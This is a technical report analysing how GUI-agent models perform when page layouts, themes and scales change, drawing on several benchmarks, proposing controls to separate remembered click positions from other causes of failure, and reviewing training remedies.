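The results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B are the best evidence about layout because the model worked from screenshots alone. The table shows its success rate and how often it opened an unrelated app. The second column is an estimate based on the kind of change, since the published results don't include the elements' positions.

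| Version | Likely movement | Success | Opened an irrelevant app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 41% | 5% |
| Black-and-white theme | None | 42% | 5% |
| Hard-to-read font | Small, from different letter widths | 43% | 2% |
| German text | Small, from different word lengths | 42% | 14% |
| Misleading descriptions | Depends on the length of the text | 23% | 37% |
| Adversarial descriptions | Depends on the length of the text | 23% | 31% |
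| Long descriptions | Content below moves down | 19% | 35% |
| Dark theme | None | 5% | 50% |

The dark theme lowered the success rate the most, though it shouldn't move anything. The new font and the German text probably shifted some elements slightly, but neither lowered the success rate. Long descriptions, the change most likely to have pushed targets far down the page, cut it by more than half.

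The long descriptions also gave the agent more to read. Ullrich and colleagues count opening an irrelevant app as a misunderstanding of the user's request, but an agent that clicks coordinates could also open one by misclicking. Qwen2.5-VL received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, yet its rate of opening irrelevant apps rose from 3% to 40% with long descriptions. This suggests that extra text can mislead an agent even when it has another way to identify elements. Qwen2.5-VL's success rate still rose from 8% to 14%, so opening an irrelevant app didn't always prevent it from finishing the task.

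A control version could separate the two effects by replacing the long description with blank space of the same height, which would move the elements just as far without adding text. If UI-TARS-1.5 still did badly, movement would be the more likely cause.

The OpenApps experiment closest to a layout test varies the screen size, which changes how much room the page has. Within each column of the next table, the theme and content stay the same.

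| Screen size | Default | Hard-to-read font | Black-and-white theme | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 76% | 64% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 70% | 52% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 42% | 42% | 47% |

In the default version, the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5 was 21 percentage points lower on the smallest screen than on the largest. A smaller screen also hides more of the page and requires more scrolling, so the movement of page elements may not explain the whole drop. The default success rate is above 41% at every size, which suggests that this experiment used a different mix of tasks or runs from the main one, so the two tables shouldn't be combined.

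The dark theme had the opposite pattern, with 6% success on the largest screen and 61% on the middle one. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast could explain the trouble with dark themes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the colors should be the same at both sizes. Screen size and theme evidently interact, so a test that varied only one of them could be misleading about both.

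The two strongest agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, also had the accessibility tree. Across the eight versions, Claude Sonnet 4's average success rate stayed between 69% and 82%, and GPT-4o's stayed between 78% and 84%. Success rates on some individual tasks varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4 forwarded a message in 20% of runs with the dark theme and in 100% with long descriptions. Each version of that task was probably run only a few times, judging by scores such as 33.3% and 75% on other versions, so chance could account for much of the difference.

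### Learned procedures on altered pages

Some agents save procedures from earlier tasks as skills and reuse them. For example, a skill might consist of opening a shop's order list and filtering it by status. If the page changes, the agent can look at it again, but the saved skill may still depend on the old layout.

Chen and colleagues tested four methods of learning skills on 355 tasks in GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. Each method learned on a source version of the site. The target version was a later release of GitLab or Magento, or a different WordPress theme. Chen and colleagues then altered both versions with their Perceptual Shift, which combines small geometric distortions with new styling and changes to the DOM. The table shows success rates in percent, from experiments with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

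| Method | Source | Source, shifted | Target | Target, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 33.2 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 |
| Mean | 46.4 | 41.1 | 35.5 | 29.4 |

Perceptual Shift lowered the mean by 5.3 points on the source sites and 6.2 on the target sites. Switching from the source sites to the target sites without any artificial changes lowered it by 10.9 points, about twice as much. Real redesigns may move controls much farther than Perceptual Shift does. They also change menus, page addresses and the order of steps, so layout alone doesn't account for the larger drop.

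The WordPress comparison is closer to a layout test because the source and target share the same database and differ only in theme, although a new theme also changes colors and the DOM. Separate WordPress results for each condition would be more informative than the averages across all three systems.

Broken skills can't explain all of the lost points, so the agents must also have had trouble with ordinary actions or with deciding when to use a tool. AWM stores its procedures as written advice rather than executable steps, and it still lost 6.7 points on the shifted source sites. WALT lost 8.4 points on the shifted target sites, where it called a learned tool only about three times per 100 tasks, too few for failed tools to explain the drop.

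Chen and colleagues examined ten Magento tasks that ASI with GPT-5 mini completed on the source site but failed after Perceptual Shift. The average run grew from 5.9 steps to 9.7, and nine of the ten failed runs reached the step limit.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to find the newest pending order. On the unchanged site, it used one learned skill to open the order list and another to filter it by status. After the shift, the second skill reached a table header instead of a selection menu. The agent tried to select an option, got an error, and repeated the action until it ran out of steps. The skill had stored the menu's position in the DOM, like the script handle "the second input", so the menu's position on the screen did not cause the error.

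These ten cases show how a learned procedure can fail, but not how often, because Chen and colleagues selected only tasks that went from success to failure. In a separate comparison using ASI and GPT-5 mini, the success rate on the source sites was 52.8% before the shift and 53.0% after it, so gains on other tasks must have offset the losses, including the ten on Magento. On the target sites, the same agent's success rate fell from 42.8% to 34.3%. A flip rate for the source sites would show how many tasks changed outcome while the average stayed nearly the same.

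The redesigned sites produced a different kind of failure. On 13 Magento tasks that ASI had completed on the source site but failed on the target, the average run grew only from 5.4 steps to 6.2, and six runs reached the step limit. When asked for the total value of the last five completed orders, the agent reported an outdated figure after a single action, without looking for the relocated order page.

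### Visual noise in RealGUINoise

Wu and colleagues tested newer models than the other three studies. Their 207 tasks, 172 on web pages and 35 on phones, cover 42 types of disturbance. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8. An agent had at most ten steps per run and passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three runs. GPT-5.5 also graded the results, and its grades matched those of human judges on 94% of a sample.

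Counting a task as completed if any of three runs succeeds can hide a loss of reliability. If an agent's chance of completing a task falls from 80% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in three independent runs falls only from 99% to 88%. A user who needs the task done the first time would experience the larger drop.

Layout changes belong to the visual group of disturbances. On phones, this group includes changing the font scale and rotating the screen, both of which can move and resize many elements at once. It also includes overlays and promotions, which may cover the target. On average, visual disturbances reduced the pass rate by 16.0% of its original value, the smallest loss of the four groups. The loss was 23.1% for changes in how the interface responds, 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content, and 35.3% for timing disturbances.

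On the same relative scale, Chaos in StressWeb reduced the score by 15% and Perceptual Shift in SkillShift-Bench reduced it by 14%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the three benchmarks use different scores, tasks and strengths of perturbation. None of them tests the effect of moving elements separately from other changes.

The benchmark has only about five tasks for each type of disturbance, so we can't conclude much from it about any single type. Losses ranged from almost nothing to 100%, but one or two unusual pages could put any disturbance, including font scale and screen rotation, near either end of that range.

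Agents often took a different route after a disturbance, even when they finished the task. Wu and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean run's steps into the disturbed run's, then divided by the number of steps in the clean run. When both runs succeeded, this distance averaged 0.81. Across all runs, visual disturbances produced the largest distance, 1.15, although they lowered the pass rate the least. The agents may have recovered by searching or trying again. As with flip rates, this measure needs a repeat run on the clean page as a baseline.

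Under visual disturbances, the study's coordinate-based agents (Claude Computer Use, Self-Operating Computer and Mobile-Agent-E) lost relatively little performance, while several agents that select elements, including Browser-Use and AppAgent, lost more. This is the study's most surprising result for layout testing, because element handles should protect an agent when a button moves.

Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues disturb web pages by editing the DOM. An edit that adds an overlay may also add entries to an agent's list of elements or change their order, while an agent working from the screenshot only has to find a button that is still visible. Many of the visual disturbances also don't move the target, so handles have no particular advantage against them.

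The agents also differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair comparison of coordinates and handles. One coordinate-based agent uses a different model from all the rest, and the agents have different prompts, control loops and ways of reading the page. The two phone agents share a model, and both passed 40.0% of clean tasks. Across all types of disturbance, the coordinate-based one fell to 25.7% and the element-based one to 8.6%. That is nine passes against three on 35 tasks, and the disturbances included incoming calls and notifications as well as layout changes. Wu and colleagues call the association exploratory and don't claim that coordinates caused the smaller losses. A direct test would run the same agent twice on the same moved elements, once with coordinates and once with handles.

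## Telling remembered positions from other causes of failure

A changed layout can lower an agent's score in several ways that involve no memory of positions, so the drops reported so far do not by themselves show that agents relied on fixed coordinates. In GUI-Perturbed, Wang and colleagues measured a drop at 70% scale and inferred from it that models store absolute positions.

### Rival explanations and a control for each

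Moving an element usually changes something else as well. Each control in the table isolates one of these side effects or removes it.

| Possible cause | How it lowers the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller target | The same scatter of clicks misses a smaller box more often | Shrink the target around its own center |
| Lower effective resolution | Labels and icons lose detail | Keep the page as it is and reduce the screenshot's resolution |
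| Unfamiliar appearance | The agent doesn't recognize the restyled button | Apply the new style without moving anything |
| Overlap | Another element hides the target or receives the click | Reject covered targets, or cover the target by the same amount without moving it |
| Changed DOM order | The agent reads the elements in a different order | Reorder the text and keep the screenshot the same |
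| Changed preference | The agent picks another item and clicks it accurately | Name one item in the instruction and record which one the agent intended |
| Weak screen region | The model is poor at clicking anything in the new place | Put unrelated targets in the same place |

The first two controls keep the target's center in the same place, at least as a fraction of the image, so a click at the remembered center still hits. If the Submit button shrinks to 84 × 28 pixels around (640, 640) and the hit rate falls by as much as it did at 70% scale, the smaller target is enough to explain the drop.

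The last control helps separate a general weakness in one region from a habit tied to a particular element. If a model misses every target in the lower left corner, the region is probably the problem. If it finds unfamiliar icons there but misses Submit, it more likely expects Submit buttons to be somewhere else.

Low resolution can greatly reduce a model's hit rate even when no element has moved. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, reduced the resolution of ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots. The hit rate of the grounding model OS-Atlas-Base-7B fell from 82.3% to 44.9%, and that of UGround-V1-7B fell from 86.8% to 70.2%. The paper gives the resolution limit as "256x784 pixels", which most likely means 256 patches of 28 × 28 pixels, about the area of a 448 × 448 image. To fit that limit, a 1280 × 800 screenshot would have to shrink to 44%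 of its width and height, leaving Submit at about 53 × 18 pixels. That is a much larger reduction than scaling to 70%, so the result doesn't establish that resolution caused the drop in GUI-Perturbed.

The drop in hit rate also depended on the kind of screen. UGround's hit rate on text targets fell by 26 points on web pages but by less than 2 points on phones, so a control run on phone screenshots may badly underestimate the effect on websites.

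In *GUI-Lens* (2026), a model proposes a crop, checks it and then clicks inside the magnified view, and this significantly outperforms clicking on the full screenshot. The improvement can't be attributed to resolution alone, because cropping also removes clutter and moves the target within the image.

Zhao and colleagues also tried mild changes in appearance: random noise, blur, altered colors and altered contrast. The largest drop was 5.3%, for OS-Atlas under blur. The dark theme in OpenApps hurt performance far more, so a tester can't assume restyling is harmless and needs to run the restyled page without moving any elements.

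### When the order of the text changes

Agents that read a list of page elements can fail after a shuffle even if nothing moves on the screen. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) tested this on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks in which the agent sees a screenshot with numbered boxes and a text list of the same elements. The list normally follows DOM order. When the researchers randomized only the list, the success rate of GPT-4V fell from 74.1% to 44.4%, and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 64.0% to 37.0%. When they instead removed the text of every element but kept the order and the image captions, Gemini's success rate was 35.2%, slightly lower than with the shuffled list.

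The study used easy tasks that an earlier agent had completed, and probably few of them. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/54, which would fit 18 tasks run three times. Both models are now old. The drops are large enough to justify the control, but they don't predict how large the drop would be for a current agent.

DOM order can't explain the results in GUI-Perturbed, because the models tested there received only a screenshot and an instruction. DOM order could matter for StressWeb's agents, which read the page's HTML and normally click by selector.

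### An accurate click on a different item

Some tasks let the agent choose among several acceptable targets. If a user asks for a hotel in San Francisco, clicking any suitable hotel may be reasonable. A layout change can change which hotel the agent picks without making its clicks less accurate, but a scorer that checks only one hotel's bounding box will count the new choice as a miss.

Yu, Yu and colleagues measured this effect in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), using saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. They took the first item on each page and used CSS to make 48 variants of its appearance and position, without changing its text. Four agents browsed each variant 50 times, scrolling and then clicking an item. The table shows how often the agents clicked the altered item and how often their written reasoning mentioned it, as judged by a language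 model.

| Agent | Change to the item | Click rate | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | Moved to a sidebar | 25.6% → 6.0% | 55.6% → 15.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Moved to a sidebar | 36.4% → 5.5% | 64.8% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Moved to a sidebar | 32.0% → 8.0% | 55.0% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Card enlarged by half | 32.0% → 68.0% | 55.0% → 65.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Moved to the end of the list | 28.0% → 3.0% | 41.4% → 32.7% |

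UI-TARS rarely mentioned the sidebar item, so it may not have noticed it. OpenAI's agent still mentioned the item in 45% of runs but clicked it in only 5.5%, which suggests that it often considered the item and chose another. An item at the end of a list may also be out of view until the agent scrolls to it.

Some variants couldn't be applied on every site, so these averages may not always cover the same pages. A comparison within one site avoids this problem. On Booking, UI-TARS clicked the first hotel in 18% of runs. After the researchers moved that hotel to the middle of the list, UI-TARS didn't click it in any of 50 runs.

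Changing the background color had similar effects without any movement, raising the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colors. Position is therefore one of several things that affect an agent's preferences. A preference for items near the top is also different from a memory of coordinates, because an agent with that preference will click the first item wherever the list starts.

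When a task lets the agent choose any item, the scorer can check whether the click landed on one and record which. An instruction such as "click the Holiday Inn listing" is better for testing remembered positions because it removes the choice.

### Comparing the movement of the click with that of the target

After controlling for the side effects, the tester can look directly at what happened to the click. On each matched pair, let t be the distance the target moved horizontally and c the distance the click moved. Over all pairs, the line through zero that best fits the movements has the slope

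b = Σ tc / Σ t².

A slope of 1 means the click moved with the target, and a slope of 0 means the click stayed in the same place. The tester calculates the vertical slope in the same way, measuring all distances in the same pixel units and keeping the viewport unchanged.

Suppose Submit moves 100 pixels to the right and the agent's click moves 85 pixels, a slope of 0.85. The click is now 15 pixels left of the button's center, but the button extends 60 pixels to either side, so the click still counts as a hit and the hit rate alone doesn't show the lag.

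If the click started at the center, it misses once the lag exceeds half the target's width:

(1 − b) × |t| > w / 2.

With a slope of 0.85, the agent would miss Submit only if the button moved more than 400 pixels sideways. A vertical move of 133 pixels would be enough, because the button is only 40 pixels high. A 24-pixel icon would need to move only 80 pixels in either direction. The same lag can therefore make the agent miss icons while it still hits wide buttons.

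An average slope of 0.85 can come from two kinds of agent. One moves its click 85% as far as the target moved in every pair. The other follows the target completely in 85% of pairs and doesn't move its click in the other 15%. When Submit shifts horizontally by 100 pixels, the first agent lags by 15 pixels but still hits the button every time, while the second hits it 85% of the time. Plotting the ratio c/t for each pair distinguishes them. The first agent's ratios cluster near 0.85, while the second's form a large cluster at 1 and a small one at 0.

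A few wild clicks can distort the slope. If nine clicks follow a 100-pixel shift exactly and the tenth moves 500 pixels to an unrelated link, the fitted slope is 1.4. The median ratio of click movement to element shift is still 1, so the tester should report the median and count the wild clicks separately.

Small shifts make the ratios unreliable. If each click scatters by about 10 pixels, the difference between two clicks scatters by about 14, which makes the error in the ratio 0.7 for a 20-pixel shift but only 0.14 for a 100-pixel shift. Here too, a second run on the unchanged pages measures the scatter.

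Anyone with the models' click coordinates could calculate these slopes for GUI-Perturbed. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each click to the target's center, but that isn't enough. Distance alone doesn't distinguish a click 15 pixels from the center toward the old position from one 15 pixels away in any other direction.

### Where the misses land

The slope summarizes all clicks, so the misses need a separate check. If the agent relied on remembered positions, many of its misses should fall inside the target's old box.

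Some misses will land in the box the target used to occupy by chance, or because the agent aimed at the target and missed in that direction. A box of the same size, equally far from the target on the opposite side, gives a rough baseline for these misses. If Submit moves from 640 to 740 pixels across, the comparison box is centered at 840. If 18 of 60 misses land in the old box and 3 in the comparison box, chance and bad aim would explain about 3 of the 18. The two boxes should contain similar things, preferably empty background, because a link in either one would attract clicks of its own.

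In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed icons on a desktop wallpaper, recorded every icon's box, and sorted wrong clicks into those near the target, near another icon, or near nothing. A click's distance from a box is zero if it lands inside and otherwise the shortest distance to the box's edge. A layout test can sort its other misses the same way and add the old position as a category, provided the target has moved far enough that a click can't be close to both its old and new boxes.

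Near misses are common even when page elements haven't moved. In a separate test of ShowUI-2B, a small grounding model, on fixed ScreenSpot screenshots, 75.9% of clicks were correct and 84.5% were within a relative distance of 0.05 of the target's box, so about a third of the misses were close. On a page with moved elements, such misses would add to the drop in performance even if the model were not biased toward the old positions.

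The agent's stated intention can also help tell these causes apart. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) count a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning names the right target and the click misses it. If the reasoning names another element, they classify the failure as a misunderstanding. They found grounding errors in 70% of a 50-task sample from the web benchmark WebForge, using GPT-5.4-mini as the agent and another language model to label the failures. This method assumes that the written reasoning accurately reflects what the agent was trying to click, which it may not.

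A click at the old position still leaves a puzzle about where the agent got that position. In a matched pair the agent sees each page separately, so it can't recall the first screenshot while looking at the second. There are at least three other possible sources:

- **Training.** The old position may be where such buttons usually are.
- **The rest of the page.** A gap below the last field may suggest that a button belongs there.
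- **Earlier steps.** In a longer task, the agent's prompt may contain old screenshots and click coordinates, which it can copy.

In this report, a remembered position means a learned habit of clicking in a particular place. An agent can also miss a moved button because it relies on clues from the surrounding elements or on its earlier actions. Testers can remove those clues by putting the button alone on a blank page, and remove the history by testing single clicks. They can also give the model a blank screenshot with the instruction "click Submit" and record where it clicks. If its misses on moved pages tend toward that point, even when the original page had Submit somewhere else, the case for a learned habit is much stronger.

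When Choi and colleagues added full screenshots from past runs to the prompt, grounding errors on the desktop benchmark OSWorld rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They attribute the increase to irrelevant content in the extra images. Another possible cause is that the agent copied old coordinates, which the displacement test could check.

### Hiding the target instead of moving it

*Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removes the target instead of moving it, and counts a click where it was as evidence of memory. The study covers 18 open-source agents and five benchmarks, mostly of phone screens, and concludes that memorization often outweighs reasoning.

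One test starts with steps that an agent got right and changes the screenshot in one of three ways. Masking puts a black 50-pixel block on the target. Erasing fills in the target's area using the surrounding pixels. Cropping keeps only the quadrant that contains the target and enlarges it to full size. Stable accuracy after masking or erasing is interpreted as a sign of memory, and stable accuracy after cropping as a sign of reasoning.

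The detailed results cover 11 agents of seven or eight billion parameters, and the table shows eight of them. Losses are in percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of clicks that stayed within 50 pixels of the original click.

| Agent | Loss, masked | Loss, erased | Loss, cropped | Stayed, masked | Stayed, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.3 | 13.7 | 98.8 | 94.4% | 86.0% |
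| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 | 7.7 | 96.2 | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 | 37.0 | 44.6 | 79.5% | 0.4% |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B | 34.0 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 69.7% | 1.4% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 44.8 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 45.3% | 0.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 60.6% | 0.8% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 | 36.4 | 42.9 | 46.0% | 1.3% |

Even the agents that lost most from masking got about half of the steps right. They may have inferred the target's position from the rest of the screen rather than remembered it. If a row of page numbers reads 1, 2, gap, 4, and the instruction is to click 3, a sensible person would click the gap. A black block may show the position even more clearly. The instruction also implies that the target exists, so a good guess may be the best available answer.

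The scoring makes success after masking even easier. Cheng and colleagues accept a click within 14% of the screen from the correct point. On the sign-up page, the center of Cancel is 140 pixels from the center of Submit, or 11% of the screen's width, so a click there would count as a correct click on Submit. A 50-pixel block may also leave much of a large button visible. A block in the middle of the 120 × 40 Submit button would leave 58% of it uncovered.

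The figures for Aguvis-7B are hard to reconcile. Almost all of its clicks stayed within 50 pixels after masking, yet its accuracy fell by 13.3 points under a scoring rule that allows much larger errors.

To test whether an agent infers a button's position or remembers it, the tester can erase the Submit button and shift the rest of the form, including the empty space, by 100 pixels. An agent that infers the position from the form will move its click by about 100 pixels, while one that relies on a remembered position will click in the original place.

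The crop results are closer to a layout perturbation test because the target moves. For example, Cancel is at (500, 640), in the quadrant that runs from 0 to 640 pixels across and from 400 to 800 down. Cropping to that quadrant and enlarging it moves Cancel to (1000, 480) and doubles its size. In general, the target moves by its distance from the nearest corner of the screen, which is far enough to reveal a click at the old position for most targets.

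The two OS-Genesis agents clicked near the original position in 86% and 96% of cases and lost nearly all their accuracy. This is close to a slope of 0 and is the clearest sign of fixed coordinates in these studies. An agent whose prompt listed the original positions as text could produce the same result, so it is worth checking the prompts before attributing it to training.

The same test suggests that the other nine agents did not rely on remembered positions. Agents that did would have clicked the old coordinates again, but these clicked near the original place in fewer than 6% of cases. They also still got 38% to 64% of the steps right after cropping. The missing context and enlarged image are more likely causes of the losses than disrupted spatial memory, the explanation Cheng and colleagues give.

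Cheng and colleagues also ran UI-TARS-7B-SFT with only the overall goal, without an image or an instruction for the step. It chose the right type of action 39.7% of the time and got the whole step right 15.1% of the time. So when the type was right, the click passed the 14% rule in about 38% of cases, compared with about 6% for a random point. The model must therefore be using some information about where targets tend to be, though it could simply be favoring a part of the screen where they are common.

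### Proposed mechanisms

#### Learned expectations about where controls sit

The run without an image is direct evidence that models have expectations about position, and the fine-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues shows that an uneven spread of positions in the training data can make accuracy uneven across positions. Neither measures how much of the drop in accuracy on a moved page comes from these expectations. A model may use them only when the image leaves the button's location unclear.

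#### Coordinates as text

Many models write a position as a series of tokens (the units of text that a language model produces). If each digit is a token, 640 becomes 6, 4, 0. Standard training rewards the model for giving high probability to each correct token, but doesn't give credit for a number that is close. If the answer is 640, 639 is one pixel off but has two wrong digits, while 940 is 300 pixels off and has one. *BAMI* (2026) describes such training as optimizing edit distance (how many symbols differ) instead of distance on the screen. This description is loose because the training doesn't count edits, but it is correct that the training doesn't measure distance on the screen.

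Splitting numbers into digits doesn't seem to be the whole problem. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) gave a model a separate token for every value from 1 to 1,000, so that each coordinate took one token. Every version did significantly worse than ordinary numbers. This may be partly because the new tokens lacked the model's previous training on numbers. Predicting a single token also still doesn't automatically reward near answers.

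#### Uncertainty about the digits

Tao and colleagues examined how strongly models favor one digit over the others. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. For a normalized coordinate such as 0.71, the digit 7 largely determines the position. A model that can roughly locate the target should also give fairly high logits to 6 and 8.

The Peak Sharpness Score is meant to capture how steeply the logits rise to the best digit and fall after it. It averaged 0.59 on correct clicks, 0.54 on near misses and 0.40 on other misses for ShowUI-2B, and 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25 for UGround-V1-2B. In both models, near misses therefore resembled correct clicks, while other misses came with more uncertainty. But the standard deviations were between 0.24 and 0.33, so the score can't reliably classify a single click. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the three averages were almost equal.

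The score also measures less than its description suggests. If m is the highest logit and it belongs to a digit from 1 to 8, the differences between neighboring digits cancel out, and the formula reduces to

score = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2),

where v₀ and v₉ are the logits for 0 and 9. The other digits drop out. A second peak, which is what a conflict between the visible button and a remembered position might produce, would leave the score unchanged.

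A tester with access to the logits can look for that conflict directly. Suppose the Submit button moves up from 0.80 of the viewport height to 0.60, and the model answers 6. The click hits the button, but an unusually high logit for 8 would suggest that the old position still influences the model. Tao and colleagues didn't test moved targets, so we don't know whether this happens.

#### Image patches and positional encoding

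A vision-language model divides the screenshot into square patches and attaches a position code to each. To click, it must convert these codes into pixel coordinates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, argue that models learn this conversion only implicitly, so it breaks down on screens larger than those in training. They added marker tokens, each of which shares a patch's position code and gives that patch's pixel coordinate, so the model can copy the nearest value and add a small correction. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL with the markers raised accuracy on the high-resolution ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark from 31.1% to 37.2%.

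They also found that Qwen2.5-VL encodes height and width unevenly, using mostly fast-changing signals for one and slow ones for the other. All three models in GUI-Perturbed descend from Qwen2.5-VL, which is another reason to calculate the horizontal and vertical slopes separately.

The gain on ScreenSpot-Pro supports the idea that converting positions to pixels is a weak point, at least on large screens. But a faulty conversion doesn't explain why a click would land at a target's old place. It should instead produce errors that depend on the screen's size or the target's new location. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (2025) reports this kind of error, in which the coordinate digits drift in a consistent direction when the position codes fail, as they can at high resolution. If the drift is the same on both pages of a matched pair, it lowers the hit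 rate but leaves the slope at 1, because it cancels out when the tester compares the two clicks.

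## What to change when an agent fails, and how to test again

An agent can click where its target used to be because it remembered the position or because the target moved after the screenshot. These failures need different fixes. For each kind of failure, the table lists a fix to try first and one that can't work.

| What the test showed | Remedy to try first | Remedy that won't help |
|---|---|---|
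| The click stays near the old position, though the screenshot showed the new one | Train on varied positions, or use element handles | Comparing screenshots just before the click, because the page hasn't changed since the first one |
| The click fits the screenshot, but the target moved afterward | Check the page just before clicking, or use element handles | More training on still pages |
| The click lands just outside a small target | Zoom in, or train at several scales | Checking for late movement |
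| A handle finds nothing, or the wrong element | Look the element up again by its label and type | Training on coordinates |

### Training on perturbed pages

The obvious remedy for a model that fails on altered pages is to train it on altered pages. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They chose rank 8, which adds about three million weights, or 0.042% of the model's parameters.

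They made the training pages with GUI-DR. Three of the training sets had 6,500 examples each, and the largest had 24,935, from eight versions of each page: one original, five restyled and shuffled, one with smaller text and one at 70% scale. For comparison, they trained on 25,000 ordinary screenshots from five public datasets. The table shows hit rates in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Training examples | Hit rate, unchanged pages | Drop at 70% scale, direct | Drop at 70% scale, relational |
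|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500, style | 63.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500, smaller text and 70% scale | 63.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500, all three changes | 63.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 24,935, all three changes, one pass | 62.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 24,935, all three changes, three passes | 61.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 ordinary screenshots | 62.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

None of the training sets made much difference to the drop at 70% scale. Training included pages at the same scale as the test pages, so unfamiliarity can't explain this. Only about an eighth of the largest set was at 70% scale, but the set that concentrated on scaling and smaller text did no better.

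After training on 6,500 examples, accuracy on unchanged pages fell by 0.2 points, which is about 3 clicks out of 1,560 and too few to count as a loss. After three passes through the largest set, it fell by 1.9 points, or about 30 clicks. On the desktop screens of ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy fell by about 6 points. One pass through the largest set lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so longer training may have done as much harm as the extra examples, though Wang and colleagues conclude that more data made the model worse.

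The drop in hit rate between original pages and pages at 70% scale also doesn't show all the damage from training. In one setting, the hit rate for direct instructions on scaled pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2% after the longest training, but the drop between original and scaled pages barely changed because the model got worse on the original pages too.

These experiments leave open whether training can help. Rank 8 limits how much a model can change the way it locates elements, and Wang and colleagues tested only one base model and one kind of training. They limit their claim to this standard recipe.

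The experiments also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. The ordinary screenshots come from the same five datasets that GTA1's developers used for reinforcement learning, yet GTA1 hits 79.3% of targets on unchanged pages, compared with 62.9% in these experiments. The training method probably explains part of the gap, though GTA1's training may also have used more data and changed more weights. GTA1 still loses about 5.8 points at 70% scale, the same as UI-TARS-1.5, so reinforcement learning on fixed screenshots doesn't seem to prevent that loss.

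### Training on several views of one screenshot

Some newer methods show the model several views of the same screenshot during training, so that the right coordinates differ from view to view.

*Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds a penalty to ordinary training when the model's answer on the full screenshot disagrees with its answer on an enlarged crop. Comparing the answers requires a conversion. If the crop starts at (l, t) and its enlargement factor is z, a click at (u, v) in the crop corresponds to

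(l + u/z, t + v/z)

on the full screenshot. Suppose the crop starts at (320, 400) and doubles everything in size. The model clicks Submit at (640, 640) on the full sign-up page and at (680, 480) in the crop. The second click converts to (660, 640), so the answers disagree by 20 pixels. Both clicks hit the button, so a hit-or-miss score would not reveal the disagreement.

The penalty is based on the idea that models can already recognize the target but don't focus on it consistently in large, cluttered screenshots. The method raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 3.80 points. The penalty supplements training on correct answers but can't replace it, because a model can click the same wrong button, such as Cancel, in both views.

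After this training, the agent still needs only one prediction per click. Zooming in at run time usually takes two, which slows every step. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) presents a single-pass alternative that is up to 31.8% faster than two-pass zooming and 1.3 points more accurate on average. If an agent already zooms in, disagreement between its predictions can serve as a warning. *Zoom Consistency* (2026), a separate paper despite its name, treats agreement between zoom steps as a sign of confidence and uses it to choose between two models. This achieved 16.5% of the improvement that always choosing the better model would bring.

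*VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In the standard method, a model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If all the answers hit the target or all miss it, the model learns nothing from that group. When the model answered repeatedly on the same screenshot, fewer than 5% of groups contained both hits and misses. VISTA instead uses eight crops of the screenshot, each containing the target and keeping 90% of the screenshot's width and height. This raised the share of mixed groups to about 20%.

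The crops move the target only moderately. On the model's scale of 0 to 1000, the center of Submit would vary from 444 to 556 horizontally and from 778 to 889 vertically. A model that always gave the answer for the uncropped page, (500, 800), would still hit the button in about 42% of crops. Training therefore rewards following the image, but less strongly than larger movements would.

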